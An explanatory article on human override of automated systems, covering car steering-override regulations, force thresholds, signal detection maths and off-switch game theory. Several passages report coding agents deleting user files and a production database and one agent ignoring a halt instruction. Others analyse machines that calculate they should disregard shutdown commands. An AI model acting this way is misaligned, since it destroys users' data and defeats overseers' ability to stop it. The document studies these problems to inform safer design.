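# How hard should it be for a human to override an AI system?

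## What does it mean to override an AI system, and how can it go wrong?

An override is a human input that takes priority over what an automated system is doing. A driver overrides a car's steering assistance by turning the wheel, and a programmer overrides an AI coding tool by telling it to stop. Designers have to decide how much effort an override should take. If a slight touch is enough, people will switch the system off by accident, but if it takes a hard or long push, some will fail to stop a mistake in time. Car engineers have worked on this problem for years and can measure the effort and test it on a track. The same problem now arises with software agents, which are AI systems that work on a task by taking a series of actions on computers, such as running commands or sending messages.

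For example, a driver is travelling at 72 km/h on a main road with lane centring on. This driver-assistance function continuously steers to keep the car in its lane. To avoid a pothole ahead, the driver turns the wheel slightly one way and then the other, and the car moves towards the edge of the lane and passes the hole. This takes about four seconds.

A user might ask a coding agent to clear out some temporary files, see that it has started on the folder with their own documents instead, and hit the stop key. Something close to this has happened. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most often, the model had tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home directory, to create a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. This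 mostly happened to people who had given the agent full access and run it without a sandbox, which limits what an agent can access.

### Overrides, disengagements and the two errors

Both of these people made an override. Whether the system then switches off is a separate matter, and the word for that is disengagement: the system stops controlling, wholly or in part. An override may or may not cause one. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which publishes international vehicle rules, keeps the two apart. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, defines an override as a driver's action to "temporarily intervene" through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering, and it lets the system stay active so long as the driver's input has priority. It also provides for a stand-by mode in which the system is on but produces no control output, so "on" does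 not always mean "steering". (UNECE writes of "driver disengagement" too, which is something else: a person whose hands or eyes have left the task.)

When a driver steers around a pothole, a lane-centring system may keep helping or switch off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, tested a gentle swerve within the lane on systems from four carmakers. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping and let the driver choose the car's position in the lane, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stopped their lane centring.

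A disengagement is accidental when it follows an input the person did not notice making or did not mean as an override. For example, a driver's knee can knock the wheel while they reach for a bag, or a sleeve can catch a key. A driver who steers round a pothole and loses lane centring is in a slightly different position, because they meant to override the system but did not want it to disengage.

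The opposite error is a failed intervention, in which the system is wrong and the person fails to override it. This can happen in several ways.

- The attempt is too weak. The driver pushes, the wheel pushes back, and the car hits the pothole.
- The attempt comes too late. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a small company, PocketOS, in nine seconds, as Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* recounts. The agent did it with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Once that call had gone out, stopping the agent would probably have saved nothing, however light the stop key.
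- The system ignores the attempt. MintMCP's *Cursor AI agent executed destructive operations despite explicit user instructions* (2026), a vendor's account of a developer's report, describes an agent that deleted files and killed processes on remote machines after the developer had told it to halt.
- The person never makes an attempt, usually because they were looking somewhere else.

Some accidental knocks are harder than some deliberate pushes, so no single force threshold can accept every deliberate push and reject every accidental knock. For any one kind of input, raising the threshold reduces accidental disengagements but causes more deliberate interventions to fail.

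Mode confusion, in which a person is wrong about which functions are on, makes both errors worse. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the IIHS release, gives the example of a driver who thinks the steering support is off and is unprepared when it moves the wheel. After the pothole, the driver could make the opposite mistake, believing that lane centring is still on and relaxing their grip, which would leave nobody steering the car.

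Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti vehicles, showed them a video of the swerve and asked what their own system would do. Most owners in every group thought it would stay on, but the Tesla and General Motors systems would have switched off. This is a problem for those two designs, because one argument for switching off whenever the driver steers is that it prevents mode confusion. However, the owners had no chime or changing dashboard light to go by when they answered, so the survey cannot show how many of them would miss a real disengagement on the road.

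Some drivers do not even know which assistance functions their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 American owners of recent cars that, according to a published catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed and the gap to the car ahead, and 29.4% believed that it lacked lane keeping assistance. A driver who does not know that the car can steer will struggle to understand a tug at the wheel, let alone know how to override the steering.

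### Force and torque

Engineers describe the effort of a steering override in two ways. Force, in newtons (N), is how hard the hand pushes on the rim of the wheel. Torque, in newton-metres (N·m), is the turning effect of that push at the steering column. For a push along the rim, torque is force multiplied by the radius of the wheel:

torque = force × radius

UNECE's rule for driver assistance caps the steering force a driver needs to override the system at 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, that force produces a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 N·m, but on one with a radius of 0.17 m it produces only 8.5 N·m. A limit in newtons therefore can't be converted to newton-metres without knowing the wheel's radius. If two hands push in the same rotational direction with equal force, each supplies 25 N.

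Some of that effort would be needed even without the assistance, since any car's steering takes some torque to turn. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates new cars for safety, allows for this in its own version of the pothole case. Under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2025), a laboratory drives the car at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 m wide and turns the wheel one way and then the other over four seconds, just enough to bring the car about 15 cm from the edge of the lane. The laboratory does this three times with lane centring on and three times with it off, and compares the average peak torques.

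### The four choices

Every designer of an override makes four choices, deliberately or by default: the threshold, the confirmation, the scope and the re-engagement rule. Each choice affects what happens in the pothole example.

The **override threshold** is the minimum input that the system treats as an override, whether a force, a duration, a number of presses or a kind of command. If 1 N·m of torque on the steering wheel overrides lane centring, the driver can steer round a pothole with two fingers, but an accidental bump from a knee could also override it. At 9 N·m, the knee has no effect, but the driver has to heave on the wheel, may not move the car far enough in time, and may swerve too far if the resistance suddenly gives way.

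Euro NCAP's scoring favours cars that take little force to override. A car gets all five points for override torque if the driver needs no more than 2.5 N·m, or if lane centring raises the steering torque by no more than a third. A car that needs 2 N·m with the system off and 3 N·m with it on earns three points, because the torque rises by 50%. It would earn none if the torque more than doubled. Only cars that need less than 5 N·m can earn a further 20 points for how the system behaves during and after the override. On the 0.19 m wheel, 5 N·m is about 26 N at the rim, a little over half of what UNECE permits.

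A designer can require **confirmation**, which is evidence beyond the first input that the person means to override the system, such as a second press, a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road. Getting this evidence can take time. Suppose lane centring yields only after the driver has steered against it for one second. At 72 km/h, the car travels 20 m in that second, a quarter of the whole manoeuvre, while the system is still steering towards the middle of the lane. A camera that has already detected that the driver is looking at the road could provide the evidence without the delay.

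Software agents often have permission prompts that look similar to override confirmations. Fortune (2026) describes settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let a user require the agent to get permission before certain actions. An override confirmation instead delays the human, and a user who is watching the wrong files disappear won't want to answer "Are you sure you want to stop?" before the agent stops.

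The **scope** of an override is the set of functions that yield to the human. Under UNECE's rule for driver assistance, a steering input overrides the steering functions, while braking or accelerating harder than the system does overrides its control of speed. So the driver who steers round the pothole can keep the cruise control. If any input cancelled everything, the same small turn of the wheel would also turn off the speed control, and the car would begin to slow with traffic behind it. A narrow scope has a drawback too, because the driver must keep track of which functions the system still controls. With the coding agent, the stop key might halt one command, the whole task, or also any other processes the agent has started, and the user can't tell which from the key itself.

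**Re-engagement** is the system's return to control after an override, either automatically or through a new human action. If lane centring comes back too early, it pulls the car towards the pothole. If it never comes back by itself, the driver has to switch it on again after every pothole and may forget. In the IIHS study, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed engaged during the override. The General Motors system could return by itself, but only after the driver had brought the car back to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes with a lag. The Tesla system stayed off until the driver reactivated it.

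Euro NCAP wants assistance to continue throughout the pothole manoeuvre. In a second test, which takes the car half a metre over the lane line, the system may stop assisting but must resume by itself once the car is back in its lane.

These choices interact, and a system can combine the drawbacks of a high threshold with those of a low one. In Euro NCAP's first pothole test, in 2018, the Tesla was the only car that did not let the driver steer jointly with the system. Seven years later, Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reported that the Porsche Macan blended its steering smoothly with the driver's, while the Tesla Model S still resisted the driver's steering and then disengaged when the driver overrode it. The Tesla driver therefore has to work harder to override the system and also loses its assistance.

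Some evidence suggests that this affects what people do, or at least what they expect to do. Mueller and colleagues also showed owners a video of approaching a pickup and trailer that were weaving in the next lane. Owners of the systems that stay on were 48% less likely than the others to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel. Mueller suggests that reactivating a system again and again is a nuisance, so people learn not to touch it. That is plausible, though these are stated intentions, and people who buy a Ford may differ from people who buy a Tesla in other ways. If this explanation is right, a design that switches off at every touch also causes interventions to fail, because some drivers don't attempt them.

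### Why the level of automation matters

The right threshold also depends on what the person is supposed to be doing when an override is needed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the important distinction for overrides is between Level 2 and Level 3.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver. Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control is an example. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, says you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which summarises the SAE standard, says a Level 2 system "disengages immediately upon driver request".

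From Level 3 upwards, the system drives while it is on, and the human may look away. According to SAE's chart (2022), the person must take over at Level 3 when the system requests it, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system makes no such request. In Britain, the legal test is whether an individual needs to control or monitor the vehicle, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, provides for on-board displays that the driver can use for things other than driving. When the car issues a transition demand, its request that the driver take over, it keeps driving but shuts off these displays.

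An accidental disengagement is much more dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2. If a knee bumps the wheel and switches the system off, a Level 2 driver should be watching the road and can correct the drift. A Level 3 driver may be watching a film, and at 130 km/h the car travels 36 m for every second the driver takes to look up and work out what has happened. A failed attempt to override should matter less at Level 3, because the system has to handle hazards by itself, whereas at Level 2 the driver's push on the wheel may be the only thing that corrects an error. So there is a case for letting a light push override the system at Level 2 and requiring a harder push, or more confirmation, at Level 3.

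Drivers' attention doesn't always match what the automation level assumes. Mueller and colleagues note that drivers' attention tends to wane as they use Level 2 systems, so a Level 2 driver may be looking at a phone when a knee hits the wheel. And a Level 3 driver who happens to be watching and sees something the car has missed needs to be able to override the steering as easily as at Level 2. UNECE's Level 3 rule accommodates that driver by requiring a steering threshold that combines a force with a duration and varies with criteria that include whether the driver is attentive.

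## How can the trade-off between accidental and failed overrides be calculated?

A steering sensor measures how hard someone pushes but not why, yet the system has to treat each push as either an override or an accident. Signal detection theory is the mathematics of such decisions. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it, and psychologists later used it to study perception.

*Beyond detection rate*, a paper on how attention fades during long watches, describes the simplest version. Evidence varies along a single scale, and signals tend to produce more of it than noise does, but the two distributions overlap. The observer chooses a point on the scale, called the criterion, and responds "signal" to anything above it. For a steering override, the evidence is force, the signals are intended overrides, the noise is every other push on the wheel, and the criterion is the override threshold.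 An accidental disengagement occurs when noise exceeds the threshold, and an intervention fails when an intended override falls below it.

The noise can include deliberate pushes, since a driver may push the wheel to prove that they are paying attention, without meaning to override anything. Tesla's driver assistance uses sensors to check for hands on the wheel and may switch itself off if the driver seems inattentive. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of the system, some of whom reported that it had disengaged even though they were supervising it.

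### The best threshold

Let p be the share of all inputs that people intend as overrides. With the threshold at c, the average cost per input is:

p × (cost of a failed intervention) × (share of intended inputs below c)
+ (1 − p) × (cost of an accidental disengagement) × (share of accidental inputs above c)

Now raise c very slightly. A few intended inputs that used to succeed will fail, which adds to the first line, and a few accidental inputs that used to switch the system off will do nothing, which reduces the second. If the saving is bigger than the added cost, the threshold should go higher, and if it is smaller, the threshold should come down. At the best threshold the two are equal, which gives:

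f(c | intended) / f(c | accidental) = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of accidental disengagement / cost of failed intervention)

Here f(c | intended) and f(c | accidental) are the heights of the intended and accidental distributions at force c. The left-hand side is therefore how much more typical a push of exactly c newtons is of intended overrides than of accidents. *Combining the unequal variance signal detection model with the health belief model*, a study of decision-making with tinnitus patients, uses the same formula and counts the lost benefit of the right decision as part of the cost of each error. A designer should do the same, so that the cost of an accidental disengagement is the difference between what follows it and what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

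### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose accidental inputs average 10 N and intended ones 40 N, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 N, and half of all inputs are intended. The formula then simplifies to c = 25 + ln(R) / 0.3, where R is the right-hand side of the equation above and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Relative costs | Best threshold | Accidental inputs that switch the system off | Intended overrides that fail |
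|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 N | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Failed intervention costs ten times as much | about 17 N | 23% | 1.2% |
| Accidental disengagement costs ten times as much | about 33 N | 1.2% | 23% |

Suppose a driver makes 500 accidental and 500 deliberate inputs, and that an accidental disengagement counts as 1 unit of harm and a failed intervention as 10. A threshold of 25 N produces about 33 of each error, for a total of 367 units. A threshold of 17 N produces 116 accidental disengagements but only 6 failed interventions, for a total of 174. The lower threshold is the better design by this measure, although the driver would find it much more annoying.

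The best threshold depends as much on the share of inputs that are intended as on how bad each kind of error is. If only one input in ten is intended and both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about 32 N instead of 25 N. If a failed override is instead ten times as bad as an accidental one, the two effects nearly cancel and the best threshold is just under 25 N. A designer who considered only how bad a failed override is, but not how rare intended overrides are, would set the threshold too low.

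The costs also depend on how attentive the driver is, which is the reasoning behind thresholds that vary with attention.

The formula also requires real distributions of force for accidental and intended inputs. If accidental inputs vary more in force than intended ones, the equation can have two solutions, and a single threshold is then no longer the best rule. This can happen because accidents, such as a passenger falling against the wheel, may account for most of the hardest shoves as well as most of the lightest touches.

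### Adding duration

To reduce both errors at once, the designer has to measure something else that differs between knocks and intended pushes, such as how long they last. A knee usually comes off the wheel quickly, while a driver who wants to change course keeps pushing.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accidental inputs last 0.2 seconds on average and intended ones 0.5 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, and that duration is unrelated to force within each group. Duration then separates the groups as well as force does, because the averages are three standard deviations apart on both measures. Combining the measures increases the separation to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, standard deviations. If the two errors are equally harmful and the two kinds of input equally common, each error rate falls from 6.7% to 1.7%.

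The best rule in this example accepts a shorter push if it is harder. A 40 N push counts as an override after 0.20 seconds, a 25 N push after 0.35 seconds and a 15 N push after 0.45 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 7 m, 13 m and 16 m in those times while still steering itself. If every push had to last one second, it would travel 36 m.

The calculation has to include that distance, because an override that comes too late is also a failed intervention. If the wait made 5% of intended overrides come too late, it would cancel nearly all of the reduction in failed interventions, leaving fewer accidental disengagements as the only gain.

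A time requirement can instead apply to returning control to the automation. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one of the two assisted modes, any steering torque above 0.2 N·m gave the driver full control. The automation gradually resumed control only after the torque had stayed below that level for more than one second. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, 0.2 N·m is about 1 N at the rim, so a knock could easily have interrupted the automation's steering. But because the automation resumed by itself, an accidental override was less harmful, which by the formula justifies a lower threshold.

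### When should a machine let a person switch it off?

The calculation so far assumes that every intended override should succeed, but people sometimes override a system that is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine built to serve a person's interests does better by leaving that person able to switch it off.

In the game, the machine can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either allow the action or press the off switch. If the action is taken, the human and machine both receive a payoff equal to its value to the human. If the machine is switched off, both receive 0. The human knows the action's value, while the machine has only an estimate.

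For example, suppose the machine estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

- Acting without asking yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Waiting for a perfect overseer, who stops the action only when it is bad, yields 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Waiting for an overseer who makes the wrong choice at rate e yields 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

Waiting beats acting as long as 9 − 11e is more than 7, so deferring stops paying once e passes 2/11, or about 18%.

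Of the 11 points in that last expression, 9 come from stopping good actions and 2 from allowing bad ones. Mistaken stops do more damage here because good actions are nine times as common as bad ones. An overseer who misses half the bad actions but never stops a good one is still worth waiting for, with an average of 8. If the overseer catches every bad action but also stops a quarter of the good ones, the average is 6.75 and waiting is not worthwhile.

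Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting or shutting down immediately. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is because a press of the switch gives the machine information about what the human wants. If presses came at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and shutting down. Accidental presses are random in this sense, so the more often people hit a switch by accident, the weaker the machine's reason to leave it working.

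The paper's example of a poor overseer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car's task is clear and the toddler is unlikely to know when something is wrong, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

### What if the machine's estimates are wrong?

Above all, the result assumes that the machine's estimates are sound. Suppose the machine in the example estimates a 1% chance of a bad action when the true chance is 10%. It then calculates that waiting is better only if the overseer errs less than about 2% of the time. If the overseer errs 5% of the time, the machine acts alone and gets an average payoff of 7, when waiting would have averaged 8.45.

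Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with too little confidence is not very useful, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is fallible, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if its estimates include some uncertainty.

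*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how bad the problem can get. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider family of models in which a machine learns what a person wants from what that person does. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the machine's reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, contains a sign error. The error is harmless half the time, but in the other half (5% of all cases) the machine does something that loses 50 points, whatever the human orders. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since the human can never gain more than 2 points, the average score is negative however well the human plays.

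Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that it should ignore the command. If the designer instead hard-codes the machine to obey it, the human can earn 0.9 points on average. Hard-coding still fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey concludes that, unless designers can rule out such errors, theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is a strong argument for basing an override on a simple rule that does not depend on the system's estimate of whether the human is right.

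### What if each side knows something the other doesn't?

The off-switch game also assumes that asking is free and that the human knows what the action is worth. A person supervising a coding agent often doesn't know. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an agent has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

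| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user should refuse on an old system and agree on a new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, partly because a user who knows this policy can tell from being asked that the code is new. So even with a perfectly rational user, the policy with the highest average payoff sometimes has the agent act without asking.

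Giving the user more information can lead the agent to ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an agent whose user sees only the first digit of the version number should always ask. Once the user can see the full number, the agent does best by running one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user gets fewer chances to say no. A designer who values being able to stop the agent for its own sake, or who doubts the agent's estimates, might reasonably accept the lower average payoff.

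*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to a series of decisions. At each step, the machine either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. These interactions carry a cost. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, keeps the costs and adds private information on both sides. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth +430 to the operator, and if a bracket is failing, it is worth −840. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a failure at 30%, so the grab looks worthwhile:

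0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

The robot's sensors have detected that the bracket is failing. If the operator treats the robot's questions as routine and judges each one by that +49, the operator will approve the grab, so asking would lose 100 points and change nothing. In that case the robot doesn't ask, and the stack is likely to fall. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would know from the question to stop the grab. Tong proposes making such requests credible, for example by keeping them scarce, because requests from an agent that asks permission for everything don't signal a hazard.

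### Who should have the final say?

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability to analyze the same question for cars. They argue against always giving the driver final authority, because drivers sometimes do something dangerous or fail to act. Their model allows for the computer also being wrong about the traffic and the driver.

In one case, a driver starts to change lanes while a faster vehicle is coming up from behind in the next lane. The computer can sound a warning. It can apply soft protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver override it with more force, or hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while. If the computer's errors about the driver and the traffic are independent, the chance of preventing the accident is:

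(chance of detecting the lane change) × (chance of recognising the danger) × (chance that the driver gives up the manoeuvre)

Under hard protection the driver has no choice, so the last factor is 1 and hard protection always prevents the most accidents of this kind. All three are equally likely to intervene in a safe lane change, but a warning only annoys the driver, soft protection makes the driver push harder, and hard protection blocks the manoeuvre.

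As an invented example, suppose the computer detects 95% of lane changes, recognises 95% of dangers and mistakes 5% of safe situations for dangerous ones. Drivers abandon the lane change 70% of the time after a warning and 85% of the time when the wheel stiffens. Suppose also that 10 out of 1,000 lane changes are dangerous. A warning then stops about 6 of these, soft protection about 8 and hard protection about 9. Each system also intervenes wrongly in about 47 of the 990 safe lane changes.

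Most of those 47 drivers lose only a convenient moment to change lanes, and preventing one more collision is probably worth that. But if even two of them were swerving to avoid a crash ahead, switching from soft to hard protection could cause more collisions than it prevented. Inagaki and Sheridan's ranking leaves this out because it compares the systems only on lane changes that are dangerous.

The case for letting the machine act is stronger when the driver has done nothing. If the car in front brakes sharply and the driver doesn't react, a warning works only if the driver responds to it in time, while automatic braking needs no response. But a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The computer could make fewer of these mistakes by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

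In earlier simulator experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues found that drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. One solution they offer is soft protection, in which the machine steps in first but the driver can take back control by pushing harder.

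## What do steering regulations say about override force?

To get a type of car approved under a UN regulation, a manufacturer must show a national authority, through documents and tests, that the car meets the regulation's technical requirements. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the tests there. Governments can also copy a UN regulation into national law, as Australia did with the steering regulation in *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities, 2018).

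Three UN regulations cover how hard a driver must push on the steering wheel to override the car.

| | What it covers | Who must watch the road | Steering force needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79 | Steering equipment, including automatic lane keeping, lane changes and emergency steering | The driver | At most 50 N |
| Regulation 171 | Assistance that controls steering and speed together (Level 2) | The driver | At most 50 N |
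| Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | The system | Enough to prevent accidental overrides, with no figure in newtons |

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) added two quite different functions and set a 50 N limit on override force for both. One changes lanes after the driver switches on the indicator. The other, emergency steering, briefly turns the wheel when the car detects a likely collision, for example with a vehicle drifting into its path. A driver can also cancel an automated lane change with the indicator stalk, which takes almost no force.

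Regulation 171 uses the same figure. It also allows, but doesn't require, the system to let the driver make minor corrections, and UNECE gives avoiding a pothole as the example. The wording fits both a car that keeps helping while the driver steers around the pothole and one that stops steering as soon as the driver overrides it.

UNECE Regulation 157 requires a steering input to override the system when the input exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The manufacturer sets this threshold as a force and a duration, varies them according to criteria that include the driver's attention, and justifies its choices to the technical service, which carries out the approval assessment.

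### Why is one rule a maximum and the other a minimum?

Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible for the car and must monitor it constantly. The car must warn the driver once their hands have been off the wheel for more than five seconds, but it may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that they are watching the road. Since the driver should be ready to correct the system's mistakes, the main danger is that the wheel resists too strongly.

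The regulation also limits how sharply the system may steer. Without this, the car could leave its lane before the driver began to push back, and a limit on force would be of little use. The car's sideways acceleration may increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second and normally may not exceed 3 m/s². If the system wrongly steers to one side on a straight road, at both limits, the car moves about 10 cm sideways in the first half-second and almost 80 cm in the first second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm of space on each side, so the driver has about a second to notice the error and overpower the steering.

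A Regulation 157 system is in primary control of the car and must handle every situation itself, including its own failures, so the main danger is an accidental override while the driver is looking away. This risk grew when UNECE raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 km/h in the original regulation to 130 km/h in the 2023 version.

Each rule addresses one of the two errors and mostly leaves the other to the manufacturer. Regulation 171 sets no minimum force, so a system that could be overridden with a push of 1 N would satisfy its 50 N limit. Regulation 157 requires that the driver can always override the system, but its steering rule sets no maximum force. A technical service that thought a proposed threshold was too high would have to argue that the threshold was not "reasonable".

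The threshold in Regulation 157 depends on the driver's attention because an attentive driver is more likely to be steering on purpose and is better able to take over. As an invented example, a manufacturer might require 15 N for 0.3 seconds from a driver who is looking at the road, but 40 N for 0.8 seconds from one who isn't. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 11 m before the attentive driver's override took effect and 29 m before the inattentive driver's did.

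The driver counts as attentive if the car can confirm that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, that they are looking at the rear-view mirrors, or that their head movements are directed mainly towards the driving task. The manufacturer may use other criteria that are equally safe. UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171 that driver monitoring can't yet directly assess whether someone's mind is on the road. A daydreaming driver who is facing the road could therefore count as attentive, and the car might apply the lower threshold if their knee hits the wheel.

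Regulation 171 also requires cars to monitor where the driver is looking. A manufacturer could therefore vary the override threshold with the driver's attention in a Level 2 car too, as long as the threshold never exceeded 50 N.

### Where did the 50 N limit come from?

The limit came out of several years of talks between governments and the car industry. In April 2016, a UN working group on automatic steering received a proposal to refine the wording that lets drivers override by deliberate action (*Driver override of ACSF systems*, GlobalAutoRegs, 2016). ACSF stands for "automatically commanded steering function", the UN term for systems such as lane keeping. GlobalAutoRegs is an online catalogue of regulatory papers.

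The draft rules required manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention", such as too much steering torque, so that the driver could still steer. In June 2016, OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, proposed objective thresholds instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). This was sensible because laboratories can test against a numerical threshold even if they disagree about what is excessive.

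By the next summer, the group was discussing override force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79* lists a Korean paper from June 2017 on the effort needed to override lane-change and emergency steering. In late August, just before a meeting in Cologne, OICA and CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, submitted bench-test results for a force of 50 N.

GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA bench study* reports that all the participants agreed they could easily handle 50 N. OICA and CLEPA concluded that this force was appropriate for every category of corrective, automatic and emergency steering. The amendments on lane changes and emergency steering came into force in October 2018, and six years later Regulation 171 adopted the same 50 N figure in almost the same words.

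The bench test is evidence that 50 N is tolerable, at least for the people who tried it. Only a comparison with other forces, such as 30 N and 70 N, could show that 50 N is the best limit. The manufacturers and suppliers also stood to benefit from a higher limit, which gives them more freedom in designing their systems.

Even if everyone in a test succeeds, the test can also miss many drivers who would fail. If 5% of drivers couldn't manage 50 N, a random group of 20 people would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Participants in an industry bench test are unlikely to be a random group, and people with very weak arms or painful hands may be the least likely to take part.

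The 50 N limit is the same for everyone, but European licensing rules recognise that drivers differ in strength. Dols, Girbes-Juan and Jimenez explain in *On the Assessment of Fitness to Drive* that a 2015 EU directive aims to have a car's main controls adjusted to the greatest force that a disabled driver can apply. This requires measuring how hard each driver can push on the steering and brake controls.

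SAE's *Reduced Effort Power Steering Modifications and Backup Systems (Hydraulic and/or Electric)* (2024) covers modified power steering that takes less effort to turn, which some physically disabled drivers use. This may not make an override easier, because if lane centring yields only when the driver applies a fixed torque, the extra power assistance could make ordinary steering lighter without changing that torque.

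A bench test also can't reproduce an emergency. The participants presumably knew the wheel would resist and had time to take a good grip, whereas a surprised driver may have one hand on a spoke. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, a driver pushing on a spoke 0.10 m from the centre needs 95 N to produce the same torque as 50 N at the rim.

A fast swerve also takes more force than a slow turn because the driver has to accelerate the wheel and column. If their moment of inertia is 0.04 kg·m² and the driver accelerates them at 50 rad/s², this takes 0.04 × 50 = 2 N·m of torque, or about 10 N at the rim, in addition to the force needed to overcome the system's resistance.

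Many cars will need much less than 50 N, and carmakers have other reasons to stay well below the limit. Euro NCAP gives full marks for an override torque of 2.5 N·m, which is only about 13 N on the same wheel. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, a study that used robotic controls and sensors in test vehicles, lists a high override force among the features likely to give people a poor experience. Drivers who dislike a system may switch it off, so a force that everyone can manage may still be too high.

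### How do testers measure override force?

For lane keeping, the approval test takes place on a curve. Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces the procedure:

1. The test driver takes the car round a marked curve at constant speed, with the system on and their hands off the wheel.
2. The speed and the curve produce a sideways acceleration of 80 to 90% of the maximum that the manufacturer has specified.
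3. The driver pushes on the wheel until the car leaves its lane, while equipment records the force.
4. The car passes if the force stays below 50 N.

If the specified maximum is 3 m/s², the test takes place at 2.4 to 2.7 m/s². At 100 km/h, 2.5 m/s² corresponds to a curve with a radius of about 310 m. The system is then steering close to its limit, so the test should be more demanding than one on a straight road. Because the test covers only one curve at one speed, the manufacturer must also provide documents showing that the force stays below 50 N throughout the system's operating range.

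The industry's proposed tests for lane-change systems also included an override test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Presentation on Category C ACSF Tests* (2017). For emergency steering, the 2018 amendments require the manufacturer to explain in its documentation how it keeps the override force below 50 N, but no track test measures that force. The track tests check whether the car warns the driver, stays in its lane and ignores a harmless plastic sheet on the road. This is a weakness, because emergency steering acts suddenly and a driver who disagrees with it has very little time to override it.

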